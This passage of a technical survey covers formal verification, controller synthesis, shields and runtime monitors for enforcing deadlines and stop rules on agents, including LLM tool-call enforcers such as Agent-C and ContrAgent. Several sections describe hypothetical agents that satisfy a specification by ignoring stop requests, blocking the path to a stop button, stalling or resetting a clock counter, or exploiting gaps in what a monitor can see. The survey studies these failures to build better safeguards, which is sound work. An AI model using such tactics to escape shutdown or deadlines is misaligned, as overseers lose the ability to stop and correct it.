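To rule this out, de Alfaro and colleagues distinguish the controller's objective Φ from the condition for winning:

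WC(Φ) = (Φ ∩ td) ∪ (Blameless \ td)

Here td is the set of runs in which time diverges, and Blameless is the set of runs in which the controller's own moves take effect only finitely often. The possible results are:

| | Objective holds | Objective fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time diverges | Controller wins | Controller loses |
| Time converges and the controller is blameless | Controller wins | Controller wins |
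| Time converges and the controller is to blame | Controller loses | Controller loses |

The controller that always proposes a delay of 0 now loses, because time converges and its moves take effect infinitely often.

One earlier condition required the objective to hold even if the environment stopped time. That works for safety objectives, but a controller that can reach its goal only after 1 unit of time would lose if the environment never let that unit pass. Another required the controller to make time diverge, which is impossible if the environment can block time. A third let a blameless player win even when time diverged and its objective failed, so both players could win the same game with opposite objectives. Under the 2003 condition, at most one of them can win. Neither wins if they take turns making moves with a delay of 0, because both are to blame.

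*Synthesis of Memory-Efficient Real-Time Controllers for Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee and Prabhu, 2011) defines a strategy as receptive if, whatever the opponent does, either time diverges or the player is blameless for its failure to diverge. A receptive controller therefore does not have to make time advance. If both players use receptive strategies, time always diverges. *Timed Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu, 2011) reports that the 2003 winning condition is equivalent to restricting both players to receptive strategies, and that most earlier work on timed games did not handle the divergence of time properly.

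A controller can propose ever shorter delays without cheating. *A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game in which the controller can move to its goal whenever a clock x is above 0, but the environment can reset x at any time. The controller proposes to move after 1/2 a unit, then after 1/4, then after 1/8, and so on. The environment can stop it only by acting sooner in every round, which makes time converge, and the environment is to blame for that. The controller therefore wins even if it never reaches the goal. This is reasonable because time diverges in a physical system, so the environment could not keep acting first forever.

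Geeraerts and colleagues also found a game in which the 2003 condition assigns blame to the wrong player. The environment must take one of two actions within one unit of time. The controller would win after either, but has no action available until then. It must propose something each round, so it can only propose waits that add up to less than one unit. The environment can let all of these waits take effect and never act. Time then converges, the controller is to blame, and the environment wins.

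In the 2025 version, a controller with no available action makes no move, so the environment has to act or take the blame. Tools search timed automata by sorting clock values into a finite number of groups, and a second change removes the blame for any wait long enough to reach a new group. This lets the algorithm process many groups together. Geeraerts and colleagues describe their prototype as the first implementation for timed games with general long-run objectives. They tested it only on artificial examples, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of clocks.

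### The cost of ruling out Zeno strategies

A designer could avoid the question of blame by restricting the model, but Chatterjee and Prabhu point out drawbacks. Measuring time in whole units enlarges the state space and may misrepresent the real system. Requiring a minimum delay can enlarge it even more. In one of their examples, a minimum of 0.001 units multiplies the number of states in the usual finite abstraction by about a billion. A third option, giving the controller an extra, perfectly accurate clock, is often unrealistic. Their own method for safety objectives uses only the model's existing clocks and a little memory (12 bits are enough for a model with three clocks).

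Even a receptive strategy may be impossible to build. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a controller must keep alternating between two places, and its spare time shrinks on every round. It can continue forever with perfect timing, but with any fixed timing error, however small, it eventually runs out of spare time.

Main and colleagues apply the 2003 condition to objectives that limit response times. One objective requires responses to come within some time bound, which may differ from run to run. They prove that if every time-divergent run of a timed automaton satisfies this objective, a single bound works for all of those runs. They prove a similar result for controllers in timed games. But the bound may be large, so someone who wants an agent to stop within 3 seconds still needs to state that limit in the specification.

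### Controllers that break an assumption

Most systems can keep their guarantees only if their environment behaves in certain ways, so designers often write specifications of the form "assumption → guarantee". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or, late in a losing match, by injuring one of the team's players.

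They give a formal example in which r is a request and g is a response:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The assumption is that the environment keeps making requests (r) forever and never repeats one before getting a response (g). The guarantee is that a response follows every request at the next step. A controller can satisfy the whole formula by never responding, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both break the assumption. If r is a stop request and g means that the agent is off, an agent that ignores every stop request satisfies this specification.

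*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) uses a robot example to show that real tools produce such strategies. The robot shares a maze of two rows and three columns with a moving obstacle. The robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the designer assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column.

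The robot is meant to wait until the obstacle has gone through the middle, and then go through too. Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs, which returned a strategy that satisfies the specification without the robot doing its job. If the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can then never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit anything. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle and blocks the way.

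Majumdar and colleagues add a second condition, which they call non-conflictingness. Let L be the set of runs that can occur when the controller follows its strategy, and A the set of runs in which the environment meets its assumption. The condition is

pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A),

where pfx gives all the finite beginnings of a set of runs. However a run has begun, the environment must still be able to continue it in a way that meets the assumption. Parking in the corner forever breaks this condition, because the obstacle can no longer reach one of its own targets.

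Their algorithm finds strategies that meet both the original specification and the new condition. In the maze, it returned the intended strategy. It applies to specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which assumptions and guarantees combine safety conditions with conditions of the form "p happens infinitely often". The calculation is somewhat more complicated than the standard one for GR(1), but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

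The condition requires only that the environment be able to meet its assumption. A robot that left the obstacle one long and awkward route would satisfy it, even if the obstacle was unlikely to find that route.

### Why no formula about single runs is enough

Majumdar and colleagues explain why the new condition cannot be written as an LTL formula and added to the specification. An LTL formula is true or false of each run separately, and a strategy satisfies the formula if all of its runs do. So if a strategy satisfies a formula, removing some of its runs cannot make it violate the formula, but it can make the strategy conflict with the environment's assumption.

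They illustrate this with two systems in which the environment is assumed to visit state q₅ infinitely often. In the first system, q₅ is reachable from every state, but one possible run repeats q₂, q₃ and q₄ forever and never visits q₅. In the second system, this is the only run. Any LTL formula that the first system satisfies is true of this run, so the second system satisfies it too. Yet the environment can always meet the assumption in the first system and never in the second.

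The same argument applies to a stop button. Suppose one office agent leaves the way to the button clear and another blocks it. Both have a possible run in which the agent works forever and nobody presses the button. If this is the second agent's only run, the second agent satisfies every LTL formula that the first does. A monitor cannot distinguish the two agents from such a run.

The designer could add a proposition, "the way to the button is clear", and require it to be true at every step. This works if the labelling function can detect whatever blocks the way, such as a locked door. It doesn't work if the agent would lock the door only when someone approached, because whether the way is clear then depends on what the agent would do in other runs.

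Branching-time logics can express the condition because they describe the possible continuations of a run. In CTL*, it is written AG EF q₅, which means that every reachable state has a continuation that reaches q₅. The exact test for timelocks has the same form, since it requires every reachable state to have a continuation in which a unit of time passes. To check either condition, a designer needs a model of the system or access to the agent's policy, and a log of what happened is not enough.

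### Other remedies

Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should do more than satisfy "assumption → guarantee". It should also keep its guarantees as well as possible after an assumption fails, keep trying when success is not certain, and help the environment meet the assumption. They describe a flight control system that must serve planes on the assumption that there are fewer than 100 at once. If a 100th plane arrives, the assumption is false, so the system could stop serving every plane without violating its specification. They find that every existing approach falls short of at least one of these goals.

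The main remedies for controllers that break assumptions on purpose are:

| Remedy | Requirement on the controller | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of GR(1) | Keep every safety guarantee at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption | Does not protect guarantees with no deadline |
| Best-effort controller | Make the assumption impossible only if every controller that achieves the guarantee would have to | May still break the assumption |
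| Assumption-preserving controller | Never prevent the environment from meeting the assumption | May rule out every controller that achieves the guarantee |
| Assumption compatibility | None, because the environment can meet the assumption whatever the controller does | Excludes many tasks, including the maze |
| Obliging games | Leave the environment able to meet the assumption, and achieve the guarantee even if it doesn't | Harder to win, and impossible in the maze |

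The strict reading of GR(1) is another reason to put a time bound in a stop rule. If the agent must respond at the next step, a missing response violates a safety guarantee while the environment has violated no assumption, so the agent fails. Bloem and colleagues show that if the guarantee is only G(r → F g), the agent can still ignore every request. It never reaches a step where it has definitely failed to respond, and the assumption that requests keep coming turns out to be false.

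Non-conflictingness is close to the idea of an assumption-preserving controller. Majumdar and colleagues also compare it with assume-admissible synthesis, which relies on the environment to choose sensible strategies for its own goals. Their method requires less of the environment, which only has to meet its assumption when the controller leaves it able to do so.

### What this means for a clock

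An invented example shows how these results apply to a deadline. Take the rule ¬late U filed again, where "late" becomes true once a counter passes 10, and suppose the designer adds the assumption that the clock ticks forever:

G F tick → (¬late U filed).

An agent that can block ticks can hold the counter at 2 and never write the report. The assumption that the clock ticks forever is then false, so the specification is true. The strict reading of GR(1) does not prevent this, even though the rule looks like a deadline. The rule's safety part requires that the counter not pass 10 before the agent writes the report, and this holds because the counter stays at 2. The rest of the rule requires the agent to write the report eventually, but only if the clock ticks forever, so the agent can avoid writing it by stopping the clock.

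Non-conflictingness rules out this strategy, because once the agent has permanently blocked the clock, no continuation has infinitely many ticks. The agent would also lose in a timed game where the counter is the only measure of time, because time would converge and the agent would be to blame.

Suppose the agent holds the counter at 2 for 10,000 steps, files the report and then lets the clock run. At every point in this run, it is still possible for the clock to tick forever, and eventually it does. The report arrives before the counter passes 10. The strategy therefore satisfies the specification and is non-conflicting, because the assumption doesn't limit the time between ticks. The designer could instead assume a tick at every step, but to confirm this, a monitor would need a second step count that the agent cannot affect.

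Of the remedies in the table, assumption compatibility leads to the most practical advice here. It requires that the clock can keep ticking whatever the agent does, so the designer should put the clock where the agent cannot block it.

An agent can falsify the counter's reading without stopping time. If it sets the counter back from 9 to 2, the run is not Zeno, the model has no timelock, and the clock still ticks forever, so the assumption holds.

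As with reward machines, it matters whether the objective refers to true time or to the counter. If it refers to the counter, a winning strategy can set the counter back to 2 and still be both receptive and non-conflicting.

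## Case studies in verification and run-time enforcement

Some systems are correct only because of their timing. The standard small example is Fischer's protocol for mutual exclusion, which means that two processes never use a shared resource at once. Suppose two copies of the office agent may both edit the client list, but not at the same time. They share a variable called *turn*, which is 0 when nobody is editing. Each agent follows these steps:

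1. Wait until *turn* is 0.
2. Within 2 seconds of seeing the 0, write its own number into *turn*.
3. Wait for more than 2 seconds after writing.
4. Check *turn*. If it still holds the agent's own number, edit the list and then set *turn* back to 0. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If both agents read the 0 in *turn* and then write, whichever writes first will back off. Suppose agent 1 writes first, at time t. Agent 2 must have read the 0 before t, so it has to write before t + 2. Agent 1 checks *turn* only after t + 2, finds a 2, and starts again. Without the time limits, agent 2 could read the 0, stall, and write after agent 1 had checked and begun to edit.

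The proof assumes that both clocks run at the same speed, that neither agent takes longer than 2 seconds to write, and that *turn* always shows the last number written.

### Clocks that drift

Real clocks run slightly fast or slow, which engineers call drift. Suppose agent 2's clock is slow and shows 2 seconds when 2.1 have passed. Agent 2 reads the 0 just before agent 1 writes at time 0. Agent 1 checks at 2.05 seconds, finds its own number and starts editing. Agent 2 writes at 2.1 seconds, on time by its own clock, then waits, finds its own number and starts editing too. Any difference in speed, however small, allows this because the protocol has no slack between the two limits.

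A wait of 3 seconds in step 3 provides some. If every clock runs at between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the correct speed, the slowest agent writes by 2/(1 − ε) seconds and the fastest checks after 3/(1 + ε) seconds. The protocol is safe if

2/(1 − ε) ≤ 3/(1 + ε),

which holds for ε up to 0.2. Each clock can be wrong by 20%.

In the late 1990s, Anuj Puri showed that a timed automaton can pass the usual safety analysis even though any clock drift makes it unsafe. He also gave an algorithm that finds the states an automaton can reach however small the drift is. Martin De Wulf and colleagues later showed that a designer can get the same answer by enlarging the guards. A guard x ≤ 2 becomes x ≤ 2 + Δ, x > 3 becomes x > 3 − Δ, and the designer proves the property again for the enlarged automaton. Fischer's protocol with the longer wait passes for Δ up to 0.5, while the original fails for every positive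 Δ.

The second proof is necessary because small errors can build up. Two clocks whose speeds differ by one part in a million drift apart by only 3 microseconds over a 3-second stop limit, but by a full second after about 12 days if nobody resets them. In Puri's examples the clocks do reset, but the error still carries over and grows slightly with each trip round a loop.

A robust proof covers the worst pattern of errors within the bound, so it holds whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. An agent that could shift its clock by up to half a second still couldn't break the longer version of Fischer's protocol. But somebody has to justify the bound. The manufacturer's data sheet may be enough for a quartz clock, but there is nothing comparable for a counter in a file that the agent can edit. Setting the counter back from 9 to 2 is an error of 7, and a guard large enough to allow for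 it turns a deadline of 10 into a deadline of 17. The agent can then set the counter back again, so no Δ is large enough.

### Commands that take effect late

Delay is a separate problem from drift, since even a perfectly accurate controller may have to wait for its commands to take effect. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, study timed games with such delays. In their example, a box travels along a conveyor belt through four stations and spends between 8 and 10 seconds at each. A controller must push the box off the belt at the fourth station and nowhere else. It has two commands, one that takes effect after 13 seconds and one that takes effect after 22.

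The 22-second command works if the controller issues it when the box reaches the second station. Measured from that moment, the box arrives at the fourth station after 16 to 20 seconds and leaves after 24 to 30, so it is certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds.

This plan fails if the delays stay the same but the box's timing becomes less certain, with the box spending between 6 and 10 seconds at each station. The box might reach the fourth station as late as 20 seconds or leave it as early as 18, so it is never certain to be there. Issuing the 13-second command when the box reaches the third station doesn't work either, because the box is certain to be at the fourth only between 10 and 12 seconds later. Larsen and Zimmermann report that no strategy succeeds.

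They prove that such games are undecidable if any number of commands can be waiting to take effect. If that number is limited, their algorithm translates the game into an ordinary timed game that existing tools such as Uppaal can solve, though its running time is doubly exponential. Larsen and Zimmermann also describe earlier work by Martin Fränzle and colleagues on shields that stay safe under the worst possible delay in their input signals. All of these methods require someone to know how long the delays can be.

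### Building controllers with long deadlines

In synthesis, software builds a controller from the specification, which requires more computation when deadlines are long. An office agent that must stop within 3 seconds needs time steps of a second or less, so its one-day deadline for a report becomes at least 86,400 steps. Heim and Dimitrova point out that such large bounds are often unavoidable when one system has requirements on different time-scales.

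An earlier logic, Extended Bounded Response LTL, lets designers write the bounds compactly as binary numbers, but its synthesis algorithm expands them into nested X's before solving and so loses the benefit of the compact notation. Heim and Dimitrova replace these chains with countdown timers and keep the timers throughout synthesis. They translate the specification into a countdown-timer game, in which the environment chooses inputs such as stop requests and the controller chooses outputs. Their software discards unnecessary parts of the game while building it, reduces the number of timers, and then solves the game using an abstraction that doesn't follow every tick.

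On benchmarks with large bounds, the prototype outperformed the leading synthesis tools for both LTL and the earlier logic. A controller built this way satisfies its specification for every possible sequence of inputs. The method accepts only safety specifications, so the designer has to set a numerical time limit for every "eventually". It also assumes that time advances in whole steps and that the inputs are correct.

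### Shields

A synthesised controller chooses every action, which is impractical for tasks such as writing a report. A shield instead lets a learned policy choose actions and replaces only those that could lead to a violation.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from GR(1) specifications, which have the form "assumptions → guarantees". A synthesis tool first computes the winning region, the set of states from which a controller can keep the guarantees as long as the environment meets the assumptions. One labelling function maps the environment's state to the shield's inputs, and another maps the policy's actions to the shield's outputs. The shield allows an action if it keeps the next state in the winning region, and otherwise substitutes an action that does.

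They prove that while the assumptions hold, at least one action is always available, and that the shield overrides the policy only when the proposed action would leave the winning region. The shield keeps "eventually" goals achievable but doesn't make the agent achieve them. With the goal F filed, an agent behind the shield could put off filing forever, because at every step it could still file later.

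A numerical deadline removes this freedom. Suppose the report takes four actions to write and one to send, and the deadline is step 10. If the agent has written nothing by step 5, all actions except writing lead out of the winning region, so the shield blocks them. This relies on the report taking five actions. If an email can bounce, the environment in a synthesis game may make every attempt fail, so the shield has no winning region unless the designer assumes that emails don't bounce.

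### When an assumption turns out to be false

Georgescu and colleagues note that an ordinary shield's behaviour is undefined once an assumption fails, and they designed an adaptive shield for this case. A checker pauses the agent when it detects a violated assumption. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, and weakens the guarantees too if they are no longer achievable. The synthesis tool then builds a new shield.

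Georgescu and colleagues ran their test on Minepump, a standard problem about pumping water out of a mine. The pump must be on at the step after the water is high and off at the step after a sensor detects methane, because running it near methane could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The team trained learners in a simulation where this was true, then evaluated them in one where it wasn't. The learners used a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network.

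| Method | Success in training | Success in evaluation | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner with no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield in the table allows any action when its rules conflict. Two methods that train a policy to respect constraints, without blocking actions, also succeeded in training, but their success rate fell to about 1% in evaluation.

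"Success" here means obeying the repaired rules. The original rules contradict each other when water and methane are both present, so during the run the adaptive shield changed the first to require pumping only when there is no methane. Its 100% therefore measures compliance with the changed rule, which is probably what people wanted for a mine anyway. But Georgescu and colleagues' theorem allows a repair to weaken any guarantee, and a designer might not want software to relax "off within 3 steps of a request" because the request came at an awkward time.

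The second test, in the Atari game Seaquest, is closer to a clock problem. A submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield is built for oxygen that falls by one unit per step underwater, but in the evaluation it falls twice as fast below a certain level. This is like a timer that starts running at double speed, an error much larger than those drift analysis covers. Shields built with the old rate succeeded in at most 1% of evaluation episodes. The adaptive shield and a shield built in advance with the correct rate both succeeded in every episode.

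With the adaptive shield, the average reward in evaluation was 58.8, compared with 75.6 for the shield built in advance and about 20 for the two constraint-based methods. Those two methods also kept the submarine safe but played very cautiously. To keep the oxygen guarantee, the adaptive shield gave up some of the duties to reach divers at particular depths. It could correct the oxygen rate because the gauge was accurate. If a faulty gauge had still fallen by one unit per step, the checker would have found nothing to repair.

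The choice of repair can determine which guarantees a specification keeps. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. Each request must eventually succeed, the devices may never have access together, and neither may have access while the arbiter is inactive. The designer assumes that the arbiter is always active, but it later becomes inactive. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the ban on access while inactive. The 2026 method can keep all the guarantees by weakening "always active" to "always eventually active again".

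It kept every original guarantee in the case studies. In the arbiter example, this is possible because the duty to grant requests has no deadline. If each request had to be granted within 3 steps, assuming that the arbiter is "eventually active again" would not be enough, since it might stay inactive for 4. The designer would need to assume a limit on how long the arbiter can be inactive.

### Shields that push an agent to act

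*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that does enforce "eventually". The shield identifies the actions that make progress towards the goal and counts the steps on which the policy could have taken one but didn't. It multiplies this count by a parameter γ, adds the result to the weights of those actions, and rescales the weights into probabilities. It also removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

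Suppose the office agent's policy edits with probability 0.95 and files with probability 0.05 at every step. After n steps without filing, the shield reduces the probability of editing to 0.95/(1 + γn). With θ = 0.04, editing is no longer available after 23 steps if γ = 1, or after 228 steps if γ = 0.1.

So the shield produces a deadline, but the designer never states it, and it depends on the policy. With γ = 1, a policy that files half the time would lose the option to edit after 12 steps instead of 23. A designer who needs the report by step 10 would have to work backwards from the policy's probabilities, which may be hard to know for a large model.

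Anand and colleagues' formal guarantee applies when the environment is a known, finite MDP. They also tried the shield on a simulated moon lander with eight continuous variables, using a crude grid in which each thruster moves the lander by one cell. With a suitable γ, the lander landed safely on its pad in 87% of 200 simulations. The other 13% don't contradict the theorem, because the lander's motion doesn't match the grid model.

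### Order and time for language-model agents

Language-model agents affect the world mainly through tool calls, such as commands to send an email or look up an order. A program can check each call before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this. A typical rule requires a customer-service agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order.

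When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate something else. With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up to the start of the faulty call. With models available only through a company's API, it has to prompt the model again.

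Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the rules, and utility is the share that also complete the task.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
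| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 37.8% conformance alone and 100% with Agent-C. Two other systems raised them to 73.8% and 82.3%.

The 100% is expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C releases a call only if the rules can still hold afterwards. A lower figure would have indicated a bug. The proof assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools. The rise in utility is more informative than the 100%, because blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful.

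Agent-C's rules concern the order of tool calls and have no operator for measuring time. The language has five temporal predicates: Forall, Exists, Before, After and Seq. "After A, B" requires B somewhere later in the record, whether one call later or a thousand. Agent-C checks for missing calls when the agent tries to finish. A developer could probably add a function that reads a clock, since rules may refer to data held by the tools. But a clock changes without any tool call, which conflicts with the assumption that only tool calls change the data.

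A newer system, ContrAgent, comes closer to handling deadlines. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule in LTLf as an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. The "next" operator, X, refers to the agent's next action, so F[0,10] filed, written out with X's, would mean filing within ten actions. Rules can also limit the number of calls to a tool or the total number of tokens. ContrAgent has a predicate for elapsed time that reads timestamps recorded by the surrounding software, but its formal model does not include time. ContrAgent evaluates predicates at each event, so nothing in the method triggers a check if 3 seconds pass without an event.

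They tested live enforcement on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

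The second model was as safe as ContrAgent but also blocked most legitimate work. Prompting also became much less useful as procedures grew longer. When a procedure had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also used their rules to grade finished runs on another customer-service benchmark. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task in all four without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded from the grading, the model completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains with no violation in any attempt.

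Both systems work mainly by refusing calls, which suits some time limits better than others. After a stop request, a monitor can refuse every call except the one that shuts the agent down. The agent may never make that call, but it can't use its tools to start anything new. Refusing calls is much less useful for the report deadline, because ContrAgent can remind the agent of an unfinished duty and reject other actions but can't write the report itself.

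### Thirty properties without a deadline

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list requirements for systems in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. They define 16 properties for the host and 14 for the life of a sub-task. Several concern ending or responding:

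- Every sub-task eventually reaches one of the states "completed", "error" or "cancelled".
- A sub-task that enters "error" or "cancelled" stays there.
- Every request from a user eventually gets a response.
- Every sub-task that the host hands out eventually returns a result.
- Every call to another agent or a tool server eventually gets a response.

None of the 30 properties sets a time limit. The first has the form AG(created → AF ended), where AF means "eventually, on every possible continuation". Because this "eventually" has no time bound, a monitor could never report a violation.

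The list also barely covers stopping on request. Cancellation is permanent, but no property requires it to happen after a user asks for it. Some properties even conflict with cancellation if taken literally. One requires every sub-task in the "dispatching" state to eventually be in progress, but a sub-task that the user cancels while the host is dispatching it stays cancelled and never gets there. The designer could fix this by adding "or cancelled", as Allegrini and colleagues do for sub-tasks that switch to a fallback. They leave checking the properties against real code to future work.

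### From the model to the deployed agent

A proof about a model transfers to a deployed system if every run of the system, described in the model's propositions, is also a run of the model. The model can also allow runs that never happen in practice, but the proof does not cover real runs that the model leaves out. Enlarging guards helps because it adds the runs of slightly inaccurate clocks to the model before the designer repeats the proof.

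This applies to requirements on single runs, such as the stop rule. Suppose a person wants the agent off within 3 seconds of asking. The request takes up to 0.2 seconds to arrive, cutting off the agent's tools takes up to 0.3 seconds, and the monitor's clock may be 1% slow. If the monitor acts when its clock shows L seconds, the agent is off in time provided that

0.2 + L/0.99 + 0.3 ≤ 3,

so L can be at most 2.475. A monitor with its limit set to 3 could satisfy its own specification and still be about half a second late.

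The designer can measure those three bounds, but they must still hold while the agent is running. If the agent can edit the clock, the model must include runs in which the clock jumps to any value at any moment. The proof of the deadline then fails, and the designer at least learns that the proof depended on the agent being unable to edit the clock.

Shields have an advantage here because their proofs treat the policy as a black box, so the guarantee for tool calls holds even if the language model is confused or ill-intentioned. A company that upgrades its model doesn't need a new proof, but it may need one if it gives the agent a new tool. When Xiao and colleagues replaced their model with a weaker one, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, although the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%. When they put the procedure in the prompt instead, the same change reduced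 blocking from 94% to 45%.

ContrAgent treats only the policy as a black box. It relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues treat defending that channel as outside their scope. The contracts can also be incomplete. They caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden. Perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded, the most influential of the monitor's labels, raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover. A proof that the monitor enforces its contracts correctly would not reveal those gaps.

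## Reinforcement-learning experiments with deadlines and episode limits

Suppose an agent runs a pump for 10 steps, numbered 0 to 9, and the pump springs a leak. Repairing the leak reduces the agent's reward by 1 immediately but prevents a loss of 0.3 in each later step. A repair with n steps left after it is worth 0.3n − 1, which is −0.1 for n = 3 and 0.2 for n = 4. The agent should therefore repair a leak at step 5 and ignore one at step 6.

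Ignoring late leaks maximises the objective, which is the total reward over 10 steps, so a better learning algorithm will ignore them more reliably. If the episode is lengthened to 1,000 steps, the agent will still ignore leaks in the last four. If the pump then runs unrepaired for another 100 steps, its owner loses 30 because the agent saved 1.

To repair early leaks and ignore late ones, an agent has to know how much time is left.

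### Limits in the task and limits in the training

A time limit can be part of an agent's task, or it can serve only to help training by giving the agent more varied experience. Whether the agent should know the remaining time depends on which kind of limit it faces. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that each kind needs its own change to the learning algorithm.

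If the limit belongs to the task, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" adds the remaining time to what the agent observes and calls the agent time-aware. The paper's simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where staying gives no reward and jumping to B gives a reward of 1. Once in B, the agent can't leave and gets a reward of −1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait in A and jump at the last step, which a time-aware agent can learn. An agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping.

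Knowing the time can also make an agent take more risks. In another of their tasks, a car waits behind a slow queue and has to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the exit is one slot away and the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it is. With one step left, the car should overtake, because its chance of reaching the exit is 80% rather than 50%. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved. Its chance is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% if it overtakes immediately. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left, while the ordinary agents settled on various worse strategies.

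If the limit exists only for training, the remedy is partial-episode bootstrapping. Bootstrapping means using the learner's own estimate of a state's value in place of rewards it hasn't seen yet. The target for each update becomes:

- r, if the environment itself ended the run, for example because the robot fell over;
- r + γv(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out.

If a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls, its true value with γ = 0.99 is 100 at every step. A learner that treats the time limit as a real ending uses a target of 1 for the last step and about 100 for an identical pose earlier, so it learns some average of the two.

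Pardo and colleagues tested time-awareness on 19 simulated control tasks, using a deep-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Time-awareness improved performance and stability, most clearly with γ = 1, where the ordinary agent's performance often collapsed. They tested bootstrapping on Hopper, a one-legged robot. An agent trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also tested bootstrapping on a task with no natural end, pushing a cube to one target after another. Agents trained on 50-step episodes reached far more targets over 1,000 steps if they bootstrapped.

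The two remedies can lead to different behaviour in the same environment. In a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another, each episode lasted three steps and every move carried a penalty of 1. The time-aware agent went to the nearest reward if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. The bootstrapping agent always headed for the reward of 50, however far away it was. Neither remedy is wrong in itself, but a designer who picks the wrong one for the task will train unwanted behaviour.

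Gymnasium, a standard reinforcement-learning library, now supports the distinction by reporting termination and truncation separately. In recent work on reward machines, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) also separates runs that hit the step limit, which it classifies as incomplete, from runs that reach a dead end. With separate signals, the designer still has to decide which kind of limit a task has.

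### Finishing before a fixed deadline

In the honours thesis *Getting to school on time*, Braun (2021) asks how an agent can maximise its chance of completing a temporal-logic task within H steps. Braun found that research on such tasks had largely overlooked deadlines, and uses a small example to show that neither of the usual ways to hurry an agent, discounting later rewards or penalising every step, is enough.

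Suppose an agent has three steps to reach a goal. It arrives at a junction after one step or two, with equal probability. From there, the safe route takes two more steps and always works. The risky route takes one step and works half the time, but otherwise traps the agent forever. The agent should take the safe route if it arrives after one step and the risky one if it arrives after two, which gives it a 75% chance of success. A policy that ignores the arrival time succeeds 50% of the time, whether it always takes one route or chooses at random. Discounting can change which route the agent prefers, but no discount factor makes that preference depend on the arrival time.

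Braun's algorithm, QTRM-learning, keeps a separate value for every combination of environment state, reward-machine state and step number. It gives a reward of 1 for completing the task, with no discounting, so the expected return equals the probability of meeting the deadline. It also extends counterfactual experience to the step number, which is valid only if the environment behaves the same way at every step.

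The experiments used a version of Frozen Lake in which the agent has to rescue a friend. A safe path runs round the edge of a 5 × 5 grid, and the ice offers a shorter but slippery route past several traps. Braun calculated the best possible chance of success from the starting square:

| Deadline | Best chance of reaching the friend in time |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0% |
| 4 steps | 17.8% |
| 5 steps | 35.6% |
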